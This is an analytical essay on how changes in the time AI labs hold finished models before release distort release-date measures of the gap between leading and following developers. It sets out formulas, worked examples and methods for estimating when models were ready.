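# How changes in the time AI labs hold back finished models distort trends in the gaps between them

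## Release dates, holding periods and the gap between developers

When one AI lab reaches a new level of ability, others follow some months later, and researchers, investors and governments track the size of that gap. They usually measure it as the time between one developer's public release of a model and another developer's release of an equally capable one. But every lab has a finished model for a while before releasing it. If that wait changes from one year to the next, the gap between release dates can change while the real gap between the labs stays the same.

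Most of the argument is about two comparisons, one between closed and open-weight models and the other between American and Chinese developers. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service, while anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The two comparisons overlap a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed.

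In 2025 both gaps seemed to be vanishing. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey from Stanford University, reported that the gap between open and closed models "had nearly disappeared" by the end of 2024 and that the gap between Chinese and American models was closing too. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported that the American lead in quality was gone. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a benchmarking firm's report on China, found that this lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. But Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reported that the open–closed gap reopened during 2025, while the US–China gap had "effectively closed".

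All of these findings depend on when models were released. Artificial Analysis charts models that developers have already launched. Stanford HAI took several of its figures from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now known as Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. The investment firm BOND, which reprinted Stanford's chart of American and Chinese models, notes that it shows only the highest-scoring model of each month. So a model that a lab finished in January and launched in April first counts in April. Some of the collapse in the gap could therefore have come from changes in how long labs held back finished models, rather than from changes in the gap between the models inside the labs.

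People care about the trend in the gap because they read it as a forecast of who will hold power over AI. A vanishing gap suggests that many developers will have similar tools, while a widening one suggests that a few companies, or one country, will lead. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, was glad to see small, cheap efforts such as China's DeepSeek compete, and told Scientific American, "We don't want the world just to be run by some big companies." The Substack writer scaling01 (2026) says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap matters because it affects who controls the future. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that labs that use their best models to automate their own research may pull further ahead and, for competitive reasons, release less, gaining power that outsiders fail to notice. The public gap could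 then look small while the real one grew.

### From pretraining to launch

Labs train large language models in stages. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. In post-training, the lab refines the model for particular uses, such as following instructions, writing code or reasoning at length before answering. Post-training can add a great deal of ability. DeepSeek's May 2025 update raised its R1 model from 60 to 68 on Artificial Analysis's index through post-training alone, with no change to the model's architecture. Gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on a large international expert assessment.

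The lab also tests the model for dangers and adds safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers who layer protections across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so some of this work overlaps with post-training and some continues after launch. Test results can add work late in the process. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests had not ruled out misuse in making biological weapons, according to the 2026 edition of the report, as copied on the blog barnoldlaw (2026). Product work includes making the model cheap enough to serve, finding chips to run it on, setting a price and choosing a release date.

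Staff often use a model well before its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which employees used widely in the later stages of its development. The paper also notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use, so outsiders seldom learn when a model was ready.

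A model's ready date is when it first has, within the lab, roughly the capability it has at release. Its holding period is the time from the ready date to the release date.

The holding period starts when a model has reached the capability being dated, which can be well after pretraining ends. During this period the lab may be checking safety, preparing the product, or waiting for a better moment, such as a rival's launch or a regulator's decision. The DeepSeek update shows why counting from the end of pretraining can overstate the wait. DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December 2024, and the improved R1 on 28 May 2025. Counting from the end of pretraining would give a holding period of at least five months, but DeepSeek was still improving the model for much of that time. Only some of a holding period is deliberate delay. The lab's motive makes no difference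 to dating a capability, but it does matter for guessing whether the wait will get longer or shorter.

The boundary is unclear in practice. Epoch AI observes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. Its model table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. How much of the nearly four months in between counts as a holding period depends on how much OpenAI was still improving the model. Safety training makes the boundary even less clear, since it can slightly lower a model's scores. The definition includes the word "roughly" to allow for such cases.

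Release dates are useful because anyone can look them up. When scaling01 estimated the Chinese lag in July 2026, they used Mythos Preview's official release date of 7 April, although they knew that Anthropic's employees had had the model since 24 February, six weeks earlier. This choice is reasonable. The February model may not have been the same as the one released in April, and nobody had comparable internal dates for the other models, so correcting only one model would have mixed two kinds of date in one series.

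### True lag, measured lag and score gap

Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, both reach a capability level of 140 on some scale. Alder reaches it first, so it is the leader and Birch is the follower.

| | Ready date | Release date | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| Birch | 1 September | 1 October | 1 month |

The true lag is the time between the two ready dates, which is eight months. People outside the labs can measure only the time between the two release dates, which is six months. Their measurement is two months too short because the two holding periods differ by two months. The trend is distorted when the holding periods change. If they stayed the same for years, every measured lag would be two months too short, but the trend would still be correct.

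The score gap is the difference in points between the best released models of the two sides on one date. Suppose that by 1 October Alder has also released a model that scores 149. The score gap that day is nine points, regardless of any unreleased models either lab has. The gap in points and the gap in months need not change together. Alder's released models gained nine points in six months. If they had gained eighteen, Birch would still be six months behind, but the score gap would be twice as large.

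Real measurements follow the same pattern. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a given score to when an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several such scores when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, for a measured lag of about 4.3 months. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported the gap both in months, which it called "horizontal", and in points, which it called "vertical", after their directions on a chart of scores over time.

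Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts also have to decide what counts as catching up. scaling01 describes three options: compare the follower with the next leading model above it, compare it with the next one below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both sides and measure the distance between them. This choice can change the measured gap as much as a sizeable holding period can. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate was four months, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the estimate to six months. The same analysis treats release dates as known without uncertainty, which is reasonable for the dates themselves. But Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so its figure may understate the true gap.

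### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Arena ratings

Measuring a lag requires a scale that can score both old and new models. Single benchmarks work poorly over several years because models eventually score near the top and can no longer be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one number per model.

The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is close to item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which expresses how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

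1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the values at once to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. The model's ECI is its fitted capability, C, after rescaling. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, provided the benchmarks it has scores for overlap enough with those of other models.

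ECI units are a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so twenty points corresponds to about fourteen months of public progress in that period. A model without enough public benchmark results gets no ECI score, which excludes most of the models labs keep to themselves.

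Arena ratings come from people's preferences. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one; as Contrary Research describes, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

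chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Stanford HAI lists Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba in March 2026. This 54-point lead means Anthropic's model should beat Alibaba's in about 58% of the votes that produce a winner. Because the scores are based on votes, they measure which answers people like, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's standing may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Analysts mostly use Arena for score gaps and the ECI for both score gaps and lags.

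### Holding period and release cadence

Labs now release new models often, but release cadence, meaning how often a lab ships, is separate from the holding period, so frequent releases don't show that labs release finished models sooner. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by 23 April 2026, at intervals of four to fourteen weeks. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek and Alibaba had gone no more than about three months between releases over the two years to mid-2025. Neither list shows how long any of those models had been ready before release.

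Suppose a lab releases a model every six months and holds each one for three months before release. If it doubles its release rate to one model every three months and keeps the same holding period, it will have more finished models waiting on average.

Launch cadence can still affect the apparent gap between developers, because it changes the public frontier, the capability of the best model released so far. Suppose a lab's internal capability improves steadily. If it launches a model every six months, its best public model is three months behind its internal work on launch day and nine months behind just before the next launch, for an average of six. If it launches every three months, the lag ranges from three to six months and averages four and a half. The average lag falls by a month and a half even though the lab holds each finished model for just as long. Faster launches therefore tend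 to make a leader look further ahead of its followers and a follower look closer to the leader.

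## How a changing holding period bends the trend

Birch looked two months closer to Alder than it really was, because Alder held its model for two months longer than Birch did. The arithmetic is the same for any two labs. A release date is a ready date plus a holding period, or hold for short. Subtracting the leader's release date from the follower's therefore gives

measured lag = true lag + follower's hold − leader's hold

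For Alder and Birch, this gives 8 + 1 − 3 = 6 months. The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds regardless of why labs wait.

The error in the measured lag is the follower's holding period minus the leader's. A constant error doesn't affect the trend, but any change in the error adds to the change in the true lag. If the leader starts holding its models a month longer, the measured lag shrinks by a month, and if the follower does, it grows by a month.

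Analysts usually summarise a trend by fitting a straight line with least squares, the method that makes the squared distances between the line and the points as small as possible in total. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the data with time, divided by the variance of time. Since the measured lag is the true lag plus the error, its slope splits the same way:

measured slope = true slope + Cov(time, error) / Var(time)

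The last term is the bias. It is positive if the error tends to rise over time, negative if the error tends to fall, and zero if the error has no linear relation to time. Suppose someone measures the lag at months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the errors are −6, −4.5, −3, −1.5 and 0 months. The covariance of the error with time is 18 and the variance of time is 72, so the bias is 18/72, or 0.25 months per month. The fitted line therefore rises by three months a year more than the true lag does.

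The bias also depends on when the change happens. If the error jumped by the full six months halfway through the two years, the slope of a line fitted to many evenly spaced measurements would rise by 0.375 months per month, 1.5 times as much as with the gradual change. The same jump nine-tenths of the way through would add only about 0.135. Two analysts who choose different start and end dates can therefore get quite different biases from the same change in release habits.

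Holding periods that vary from model to model, without getting longer or shorter over time, add scatter to the trend but, on average, no slope. With few data points, though, a couple of unusually long holds near one end could still tilt the line by chance. This is a risk for yaroslavvb's trend, which is based on only 23 points because only 23 of the 324 open models tracked set a new open-weight record.

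### Which changes push the gap which way

An apparent convergence is a fall in the measured gap without a matching fall in the true gap, and an apparent divergence is a rise without a matching rise. The signs in the formula determine which changes in the holding period produce each one.

| Change in holding period | Effect on the measured lag | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's hold shrinks | Rises | Apparent divergence |
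| Leader's hold grows | Falls | Apparent convergence |
| Follower's hold shrinks | Falls | Apparent convergence |
| Follower's hold grows | Rises | Apparent divergence |

If both holds shrink by the same number of months, the effects on the measured lag cancel. If they shrink by the same proportion, the longer hold loses more months. Suppose competition makes every lab halve its wait, cutting the leader's hold from six months to three and the follower's from two to one. The error goes from −4 months to −2, so the measured lag grows by two months even if the true lag stays the same. If the whole industry starts releasing sooner, leaders will therefore tend to appear further ahead, provided they were waiting longer to begin with.

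### A worked case

Now suppose Alder and Birch have different dates. Birch is always ten months behind Alder and holds each model for one month. Alder holds its model for seven months at the first capability level but for only one month at the second. Seven months is realistic because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released about seven months later, in March 2023.

| | Level 100 | Level 160 |
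|---|---|---|
| Alder ready | 1 January, year 1 | 1 July, year 3 |
| Alder releases | 1 August, year 1 | 1 August, year 3 |
| Birch ready | 1 November, year 1 | 1 May, year 4 |
| Birch releases | 1 December, year 1 | 1 June, year 4 |
| True lag | 10 months | 10 months |
| Measured lag | 4 months | 10 months |

In the formula, the measured lag rises from 10 + 1 − 7 = 4 months to 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 months. Anyone working from release dates would conclude that Birch was falling much further behind, even though its actual lag had not changed.

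Lengthening the hold has the opposite effect. If Alder goes from a one-month hold to a seven-month hold, perhaps because it has become more cautious about safety or has fewer chips to serve customers with, the measured lag falls from ten months to four. Birch seems to have closed most of the gap, even though it still finishes its models just as far behind Alder as before.

### Why "leaders stopped sitting on models" cannot explain a closing gap

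A sceptic might argue that the gap closed only because leading labs changed their release habits, not because other labs really caught up. In this view, leading labs used to hold back finished models for many months and now release them almost at once, which must have affected the measured gaps because those depend on release dates.

The last step of this argument gets the direction wrong, though the rest may be right. While the leader holds back a finished model, outsiders cannot count it, so the leader looks less far ahead than it is. When the leader stops holding models back, outsiders see its full lead and the measured gap grows.

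Releasing a hidden model cannot shrink the measured gap, because the gap never included that model. It is easy to think otherwise because a hidden model is an advantage, and a leader who gives up an advantage seems likely to end up less far ahead.

If leaders did shorten their holds while the measured gap was falling, the real convergence was larger than the measured one. Suppose the measured lag fell from ten months to six while the leader's hold fell from four months to two, and the follower held its models for one month throughout. The true lag is the measured lag plus the leader's hold minus the follower's, so it fell from 13 months to 7. That is a drop of six months, compared with a measured drop of four.

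To explain away a convergence, then, a sceptic needs leaders to have waited longer than before or followers to have waited less.

### The size of the gap and its direction

Hidden models make today's gap look too small if the leader holds its models for longer than the follower does. For example, if leaders always hold their models three months longer, a follower with a measured lag of zero is still three months behind. Epoch AI's caution that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models is about the size of the gap. The caution can be correct even when the measured trend is sound, because a constant difference in holding periods does not change the trend.

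A trend can also be wrong when its latest figure is correct. At the end of the worked case, both labs hold their models for one month, so the final measured lag of ten months is correct, but the figure from the first year was too low. Evidence that a lab is holding back a strong model today is therefore not enough to correct a trend. Correcting it also requires knowing how long labs held their models at the start.

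### Gaps in points

The same correction applies to score gaps. On any given day, the leader's best public model has the capability that the leader reached one holding period ago. The follower's best public model has the capability that the leader reached longer ago, by the true lag plus the follower's hold. If the labs release models continuously and capability rises at a steady rate, then

score gap = points per month × (true lag + follower's hold − leader's hold)

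At two ECI points a month, the score gap in the worked case grows from 8 points to 20.

Two points a month is a convenient rate based on Epoch AI's estimate that the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, or four months. Its October 2025 estimate of about 7 points, or three months, gives 2.3 points a month. The two-point rate is probably on the high side. The stricter estimate of six months would give 1.3 points a month. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, so public progress over that period was roughly one point a month. At that rate, the worked case would go from 4 points to 10. The direction is the same, but anyone converting points into months should check where the rate came from.

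Faster progress also widens a score gap with no change in months, a problem that economists have met before. The economist Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, compared groups and regions both "vertically", by the difference in some indicator on one date, and "horizontally", by the number of years between the dates at which they reached the same level. In one of the examples, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37 percent higher than women's, and women had just reached the level that men had reached in 1969, seven years earlier. For steady exponential growth, Sicherl showed that

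time lag = ln(ratio of the two levels) / growth rate

The seven-year lag thus implies that men's wages were growing by about 4.5 percent a year. At half that growth, the same 37 percent difference would have meant a lag of fourteen years. ECI gaps are differences in points rather than ratios, so converting them to lags doesn't require a logarithm. But we still can't tell from a gap in points whether a follower is falling further behind in time unless we also know how fast the leader's score was rising.

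### How much a shrinking hold can do

A holding period cannot fall below zero, so a leader that starts with a seven-month hold can add at most seven months in total to the measured lag by releasing sooner. If the hold falls by three months a year, it reaches zero after two years and four months, and any further widening of the lag after that must have another cause.

The limit is tighter for followers that release quickly. If an open-weight lab holds its models for one month, releasing sooner can make the gap appear to shrink by at most one month. If the measured lag fell by six months over the same period, something else must explain the other five. There is no fixed limit on how much a lengthening hold can distort the trend, although a lab that waits long enough will have a better model ready before it releases the old one.

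For this reason it is risky to extend a lag trend into the future. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the open–closed lag on Artificial Analysis's index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the line reached zero around the date in the title. The prediction was partly a joke, and when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. But even if the index had been the right measure, any part of the lag's decline that came from followers releasing sooner would have stopped once they had no holding period left to cut.

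A shrinking hold also makes the leader seem to speed up. On 1 August of year 1, Alder's best public model had the capability that the lab had reached on 1 January of that year. On 1 August of year 3, its best public model had the capability that the lab had reached on 1 July of that year. The public therefore saw 30 months of progress in 24 months, so the public frontier rose 1.25 times as fast as the true one, at 2.5 points a month instead of two. Once the hold settles at one month, the public rate returns to two points a month. An observer could easily mistake this for a boom followed by a slowdown, even though the pace inside the lab never changed.

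In the reverse case, where Alder's hold grows from one month to seven over 24 months, the public sees only 18 months of progress in that time, and the frontier seems to move at three-quarters of its true speed. This gives a rough way to check claims that a gap only seemed to narrow because leaders were holding models for longer. If so, the leaders' public progress should have slowed at about the same time, unless their real progress sped up enough to offset the longer holds.

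Epidemiologists have the same problem with the delay between an infection and its appearance in the case counts. In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic and estimated its growth from the reported cases. A constant delay did not bias their estimate of the basic reproductive number, the number of people each patient infects early on. Doubling or halving the delay did, and they thought this might be the hardest bias to detect because the share of positive tests hardly changed. Bajaj, Thompson and Lambert (2025), in *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts*, note that delays often shorten during an outbreak as health systems improve. Pitzer and colleagues suggest collecting the dates of symptoms, test and report for each patient. The equivalent for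 AI would be to collect the date each model was ready.

### Where a change shows up on the chart

A measured lag has two release dates, so an analyst must choose which one to plot it at. DeepSeek's R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after about 4.3 months. Backward dating plots that lag at the release of the follower, R1, in January 2025, and shows how old o1-preview was by then. Forward dating plots it at the release of the leader, o1-preview, in September 2024, and shows how long its lead would last. Sicherl drew a similar distinction between "ex-post" distances, which are measured back from the level the follower has reached, and "ex-ante" distances, which depend on when the follower will reach the leader's present level.

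Most analysts of AI date gaps backward because the right-hand end of a forward-dated chart tends to show a convergence that may disappear as more data comes in. Under forward dating, a lead appears on the chart only after a follower has matched it. The leads of the past few months that already appear are therefore those that followers closed quickly, while the longer ones are still open and missing.

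The choice also affects when a change in holding periods becomes visible.

| What changes | Backward dating | Forward dating |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's hold | Shows up late, by one measured lag | Shows up when it happens |
| Follower's hold | Shows up when it happens | Shows up early, by one measured lag |

Suppose Alder keeps its seven-month hold until year 3, then cuts it to one month for the model it releases on 1 August of that year. Forward dating puts the jump in the measured lag at 1 August. Backward dating puts it at 1 June of year 4, when Birch releases a model just as good. Someone trying to explain a backward-dated lag from the middle of year 4 should therefore look at how long Alder was holding models in the summer of year 3, not in year 4.

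If Birch is the one that changes its hold, forward dating places the resulting shift in the measured lag several months before the change. An analyst comparing the chart with a timeline of events might rule out the real cause because it seemed to come after the shift.

The choice between forward and backward dating can also change the slope. In the gradual version of the worked case, the measured lag rises by six months. Forward dating spreads that rise over the 24 months between Alder's two releases, giving a slope of 0.25 months per month, while backward dating spreads it over the 30 months between Birch's, giving 0.2. If both labs release models continuously, the backward-dated lag on 1 August of year 3 is only eight months, although the score gap has already reached its full 20 points. Score gaps change on the day a leader's hold changes, but backward-dated lags take months to follow,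 so the two kinds of chart can seem inconsistent for a while, even though they cover the same labs.

Epoch AI's method is also backward-looking, but it gives a figure for every day, not only release days. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by one day each day without a new open record. An average of these daily figures reflects how often open labs release models as well as how long they hold them back.

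### The break-even change

Nobody outside the labs knows most holding periods exactly. It is still possible to ask how much they would have to have changed to explain a trend. The break-even change is the change in holding periods that would by itself produce the whole of a measured trend. For a given change in the measured lag, it satisfies

change in follower's hold − change in leader's hold = change in measured lag

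If the measured lag fell from nine months to five, the break-even change is four months. The leader's hold could have grown by four months, the follower's could have shrunk by four months, or the two changes could add up to four months, such as two each. If the trend is given as a slope, multiplying the slope by the length of the period gives the total change in the lag.

The next step is to compare that with what the holds could have done. Suppose the evidence gives only these ranges:

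| | Hold at the start | Hold at the end | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months | −5 to +1 months |
| Follower | 0.5 to 2 months | 0 to 1 month | −2 to +0.5 months |

In the case most favourable to a sceptic, the follower's hold shrank by two months and the leader's grew by one. Together these changes would take three months off the measured lag, which is short of the four-month break-even change, so the true lag must have fallen by at least a month. At the other extreme, the leader's hold shrank by five months and the follower's grew by half a month. These changes would have added five and a half months to the measured lag, so the true lag would have fallen by nine and a half months. There was therefore some real convergence, but the ranges are too wide to show how much.

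If the measured lag had fallen by only two months, we could not tell from the same ranges whether the true lag had fallen or risen. It could have fallen by as much as seven and a half months or risen by as much as one month.

This approach tolerates a constant error in the readiness dates, because only changes in the holds matter. If an analyst dates every model's readiness two months too early, all the holds come out two months too long, but the changes are still correct. An analyst should worry about errors that affect old and new models differently, because those do not cancel.

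The same test applies to official estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For the open models of January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Taking the middle of each range, the lag fell by about two and a half months. Quicker releases by open labs could explain the whole drop only if those labs were holding their models for at least two and a half months in 2025. Otherwise, closed labs must have lengthened their holds, or the true lag must have fallen. The midpoints are rough because the four-month and seven-month figures come from different sets of tests.

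### Premises behind the arithmetic

So far each side has had a single holding period, but real comparisons are usually between groups, such as all closed labs and all open ones. The first lab in a group to have a capability may not be the first to release it. Suppose Alder has a model ready on 1 January and releases it on 1 June, while a third lab in the same group, Cedar, has an equally good one ready on 1 March and releases it on 1 April. The group's effective hold is the three months from 1 January, when Alder had the capability, to 1 April, when Cedar made it public, though Alder held its model for five months and Cedar for one.

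A group's hold can change even if no lab changes how long it holds models back. Before Cedar joined, the group's hold was Alder's five months. Cedar's arrival cut it to three, which made followers look two months further behind. For trends between groups, the relevant hold is the time from the group's first ready date to its first release at each capability level, which can differ from the average of its members' holds.

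The formula also assumes that the model is equally capable on its ready date and its release date. As with DeepSeek's R1, an analyst who starts counting before post-training is finished overestimates the holding period. A constant error would not affect the trend, but this one may well have grown, because a growing share of a model's ability comes from post-training.

If a leader always holds finished models for two months, but its post-training time rises from one month to five, an analyst who counts from the end of pretraining would see the hold grow from three months to seven. Correcting the measured trend with those figures would remove four months of real convergence. A bad estimate of holding periods can therefore distort the trend as much as ignoring them.

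The last premise is that the follower's progress does not depend on when the leader releases its model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes labs with less computing power copying leaders' methods and training on the outputs of their released models. The newsletter Interconnects, however, argues that such training contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model. If followers do learn from released models, a leader that releases sooner shortens the true lag. Suppose Birch needs nine months after Alder's release to match Alder's model, then holds its own for one month. When Alder's hold falls from seven months to one, the true lag falls from 16 months to 10, while the measured lag stays at 10.

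## How outsiders can tell when a model was ready

The break-even test needs a range for each holding period. Labs rarely publish the date a model was ready, so outsiders usually have to work out the earliest and latest dates possible. If a model was released on 1 May and a tester outside the lab was already using it on 1 March, the lab held it for at least two months. If the model also learned in training about an event of 1 February, the lab finished it no earlier than that date and held it for at most three months.

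### Statements about training

A lab sometimes announces when a model finished training. The time from that date to the release can equal the holding period or overstate it by several months, depending on what the lab means by "finished". Even pretraining can have more than one stage. The makers of OLMo 2, an open model, trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, better one (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). For a model like that, "finished training" could refer to the end of either stage or to the end of post-training.

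The time from the end of pretraining to release is only the maximum time a lab could have held back a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended, but it may have spent part of that time improving the model. If a lab dates one model from the end of pretraining and a later one from the end of post-training, its hold will seem to have shrunk even if nothing about its releases has changed.

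### Access for outside testers

Before releasing a model, labs often lend it to outside testers such as METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do without human help. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it seems to have held GPT-5 for at least four weeks. An AI model compiled the dates, and miclchen spot-checked them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) confirms that the evaluation came before release but gives no dates.

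This kind of evidence usually makes the hold look too short, because the lab had the model before giving anyone else access. It is hard to tell how much too short, but METR has published one guess. In November 2025 it forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become, starting from a new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and assumed that OpenAI could have had similarly capable models 60 days before the release. METR had received the final version on 7 November, and OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) announced the release on 19 November, so the access date proves only that the hold lasted at least 12 days, a fifth of what METR assumed. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and did not publish the confidential information OpenAI later gave it.

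An access date can also make the hold look too long if the testers received an unfinished model. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually helpful because it identifies the final version. METR received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed four days later that the second was final. Outside testers had access to GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its release on 13 May, but OpenAI gave them versions from different stages of training. The March version may have been much weaker than the released model, so the hold could have been shorter than two and a half months.

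The main danger for trends is that labs change how early they let testers in. METR received o1-preview nine days before its release in September 2024 and GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The hold appears to have tripled, but it may not have changed at all. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual. Regulation could have a similar effect. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most evaluations. If labs start following that guidance, they will give testers earlier access even if they don't hold models back for longer.

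Testers do not always publish the date they received a model either. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say when.

Anonymous trials can also provide a minimum for how long a lab held a model back. If a lab enters an unreleased model in a public ranking such as Arena under a code name, the model was working by the day it first appeared. An analyst still needs the lab to confirm which model it was, because the lab might try several versions and release a different one.

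### Declared training cutoffs

Many developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A lab cannot finish a model before collecting its training data, so it cannot have held back the finished model for longer than the time from cutoff to release. That time is usually much longer than the actual hold, because it also includes most of the work of making the model.

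Anthropic's Claude models show why the time from training-data cutoff to release is a misleading measure of how long a lab held a model back. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists an August 2025 cutoff for both Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Counting from the end of August, that interval is about three months for Opus 4.5 and about five for Opus 4.6, or up to a month more for each if the cutoff fell earlier in August. If these were holding periods, Anthropic would have held Opus 4.6 over two months longer, and anyone who used them to correct release dates would add over two months to Anthropic's true lead. More likely, both models used much the same pretraining data and Opus 4.6 had more post-training, though Anthropic does not say so.

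A model's cutoff and the date an outside tester got access to it give a range for how long the lab held it back. Britain's AI Security Institute began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, 11 days before its release. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before release. If those versions were about as capable as the released ones, Anthropic held Opus 4.5 for between 11 days and three months, and Opus 4.6 for between 12 days and five months. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the hold could have shortened by two and a half months or lengthened by more than four and a half, so we can't tell which way it changed.

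The range for GPT-5 is wider still. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives its reported cutoff as September 2024, more than ten months before release, while METR's access proves only that the model was ready at least four weeks before release. The same paper found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Detecting a cutoff from the model

When a developer declares no cutoff, or a doubtful one, researchers can estimate the cutoff by testing the model. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote a test called *LLMLagBench*, with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They picked the questions by hand from some 8,400 candidates, keeping those that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

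A second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the correct one. A statistical method then checks the scores, ordered by event date, for sudden drops. If a model answers well up to a certain month and badly afterwards, its training data probably ended around then. Some models show two drops, perhaps because their developers added a smaller amount of newer data late in training.

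| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Cutoffs detected by the test | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
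| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

The latest detected cutoff is within about two months of the declared one for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but seven months early for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten months early for gpt-oss-120b. Asking the model for its cutoff is less accurate in most of these cases. The test errs partly because developers train models to decline questions about recent events, so a model may refuse to answer even though its training data covered the event. Model size also affects the result. Google declares the same cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the test put the smaller model's cutoff four months earlier. Most of these errors make the cutoff look too early and the maximum hold too long.

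*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a model predicts dated text instead of using its answers. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how poorly they predict a passage. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. A model that trained mostly on the versions from one month should predict those best, so the month with the lowest perplexity indicates which version it learned.

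Measuring a model's perplexity on Wikipedia pages from different months worked well for models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for that month. But the RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were older versions, many of them from web archives. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters often miss pages that differ only in details such as footnote numbering.

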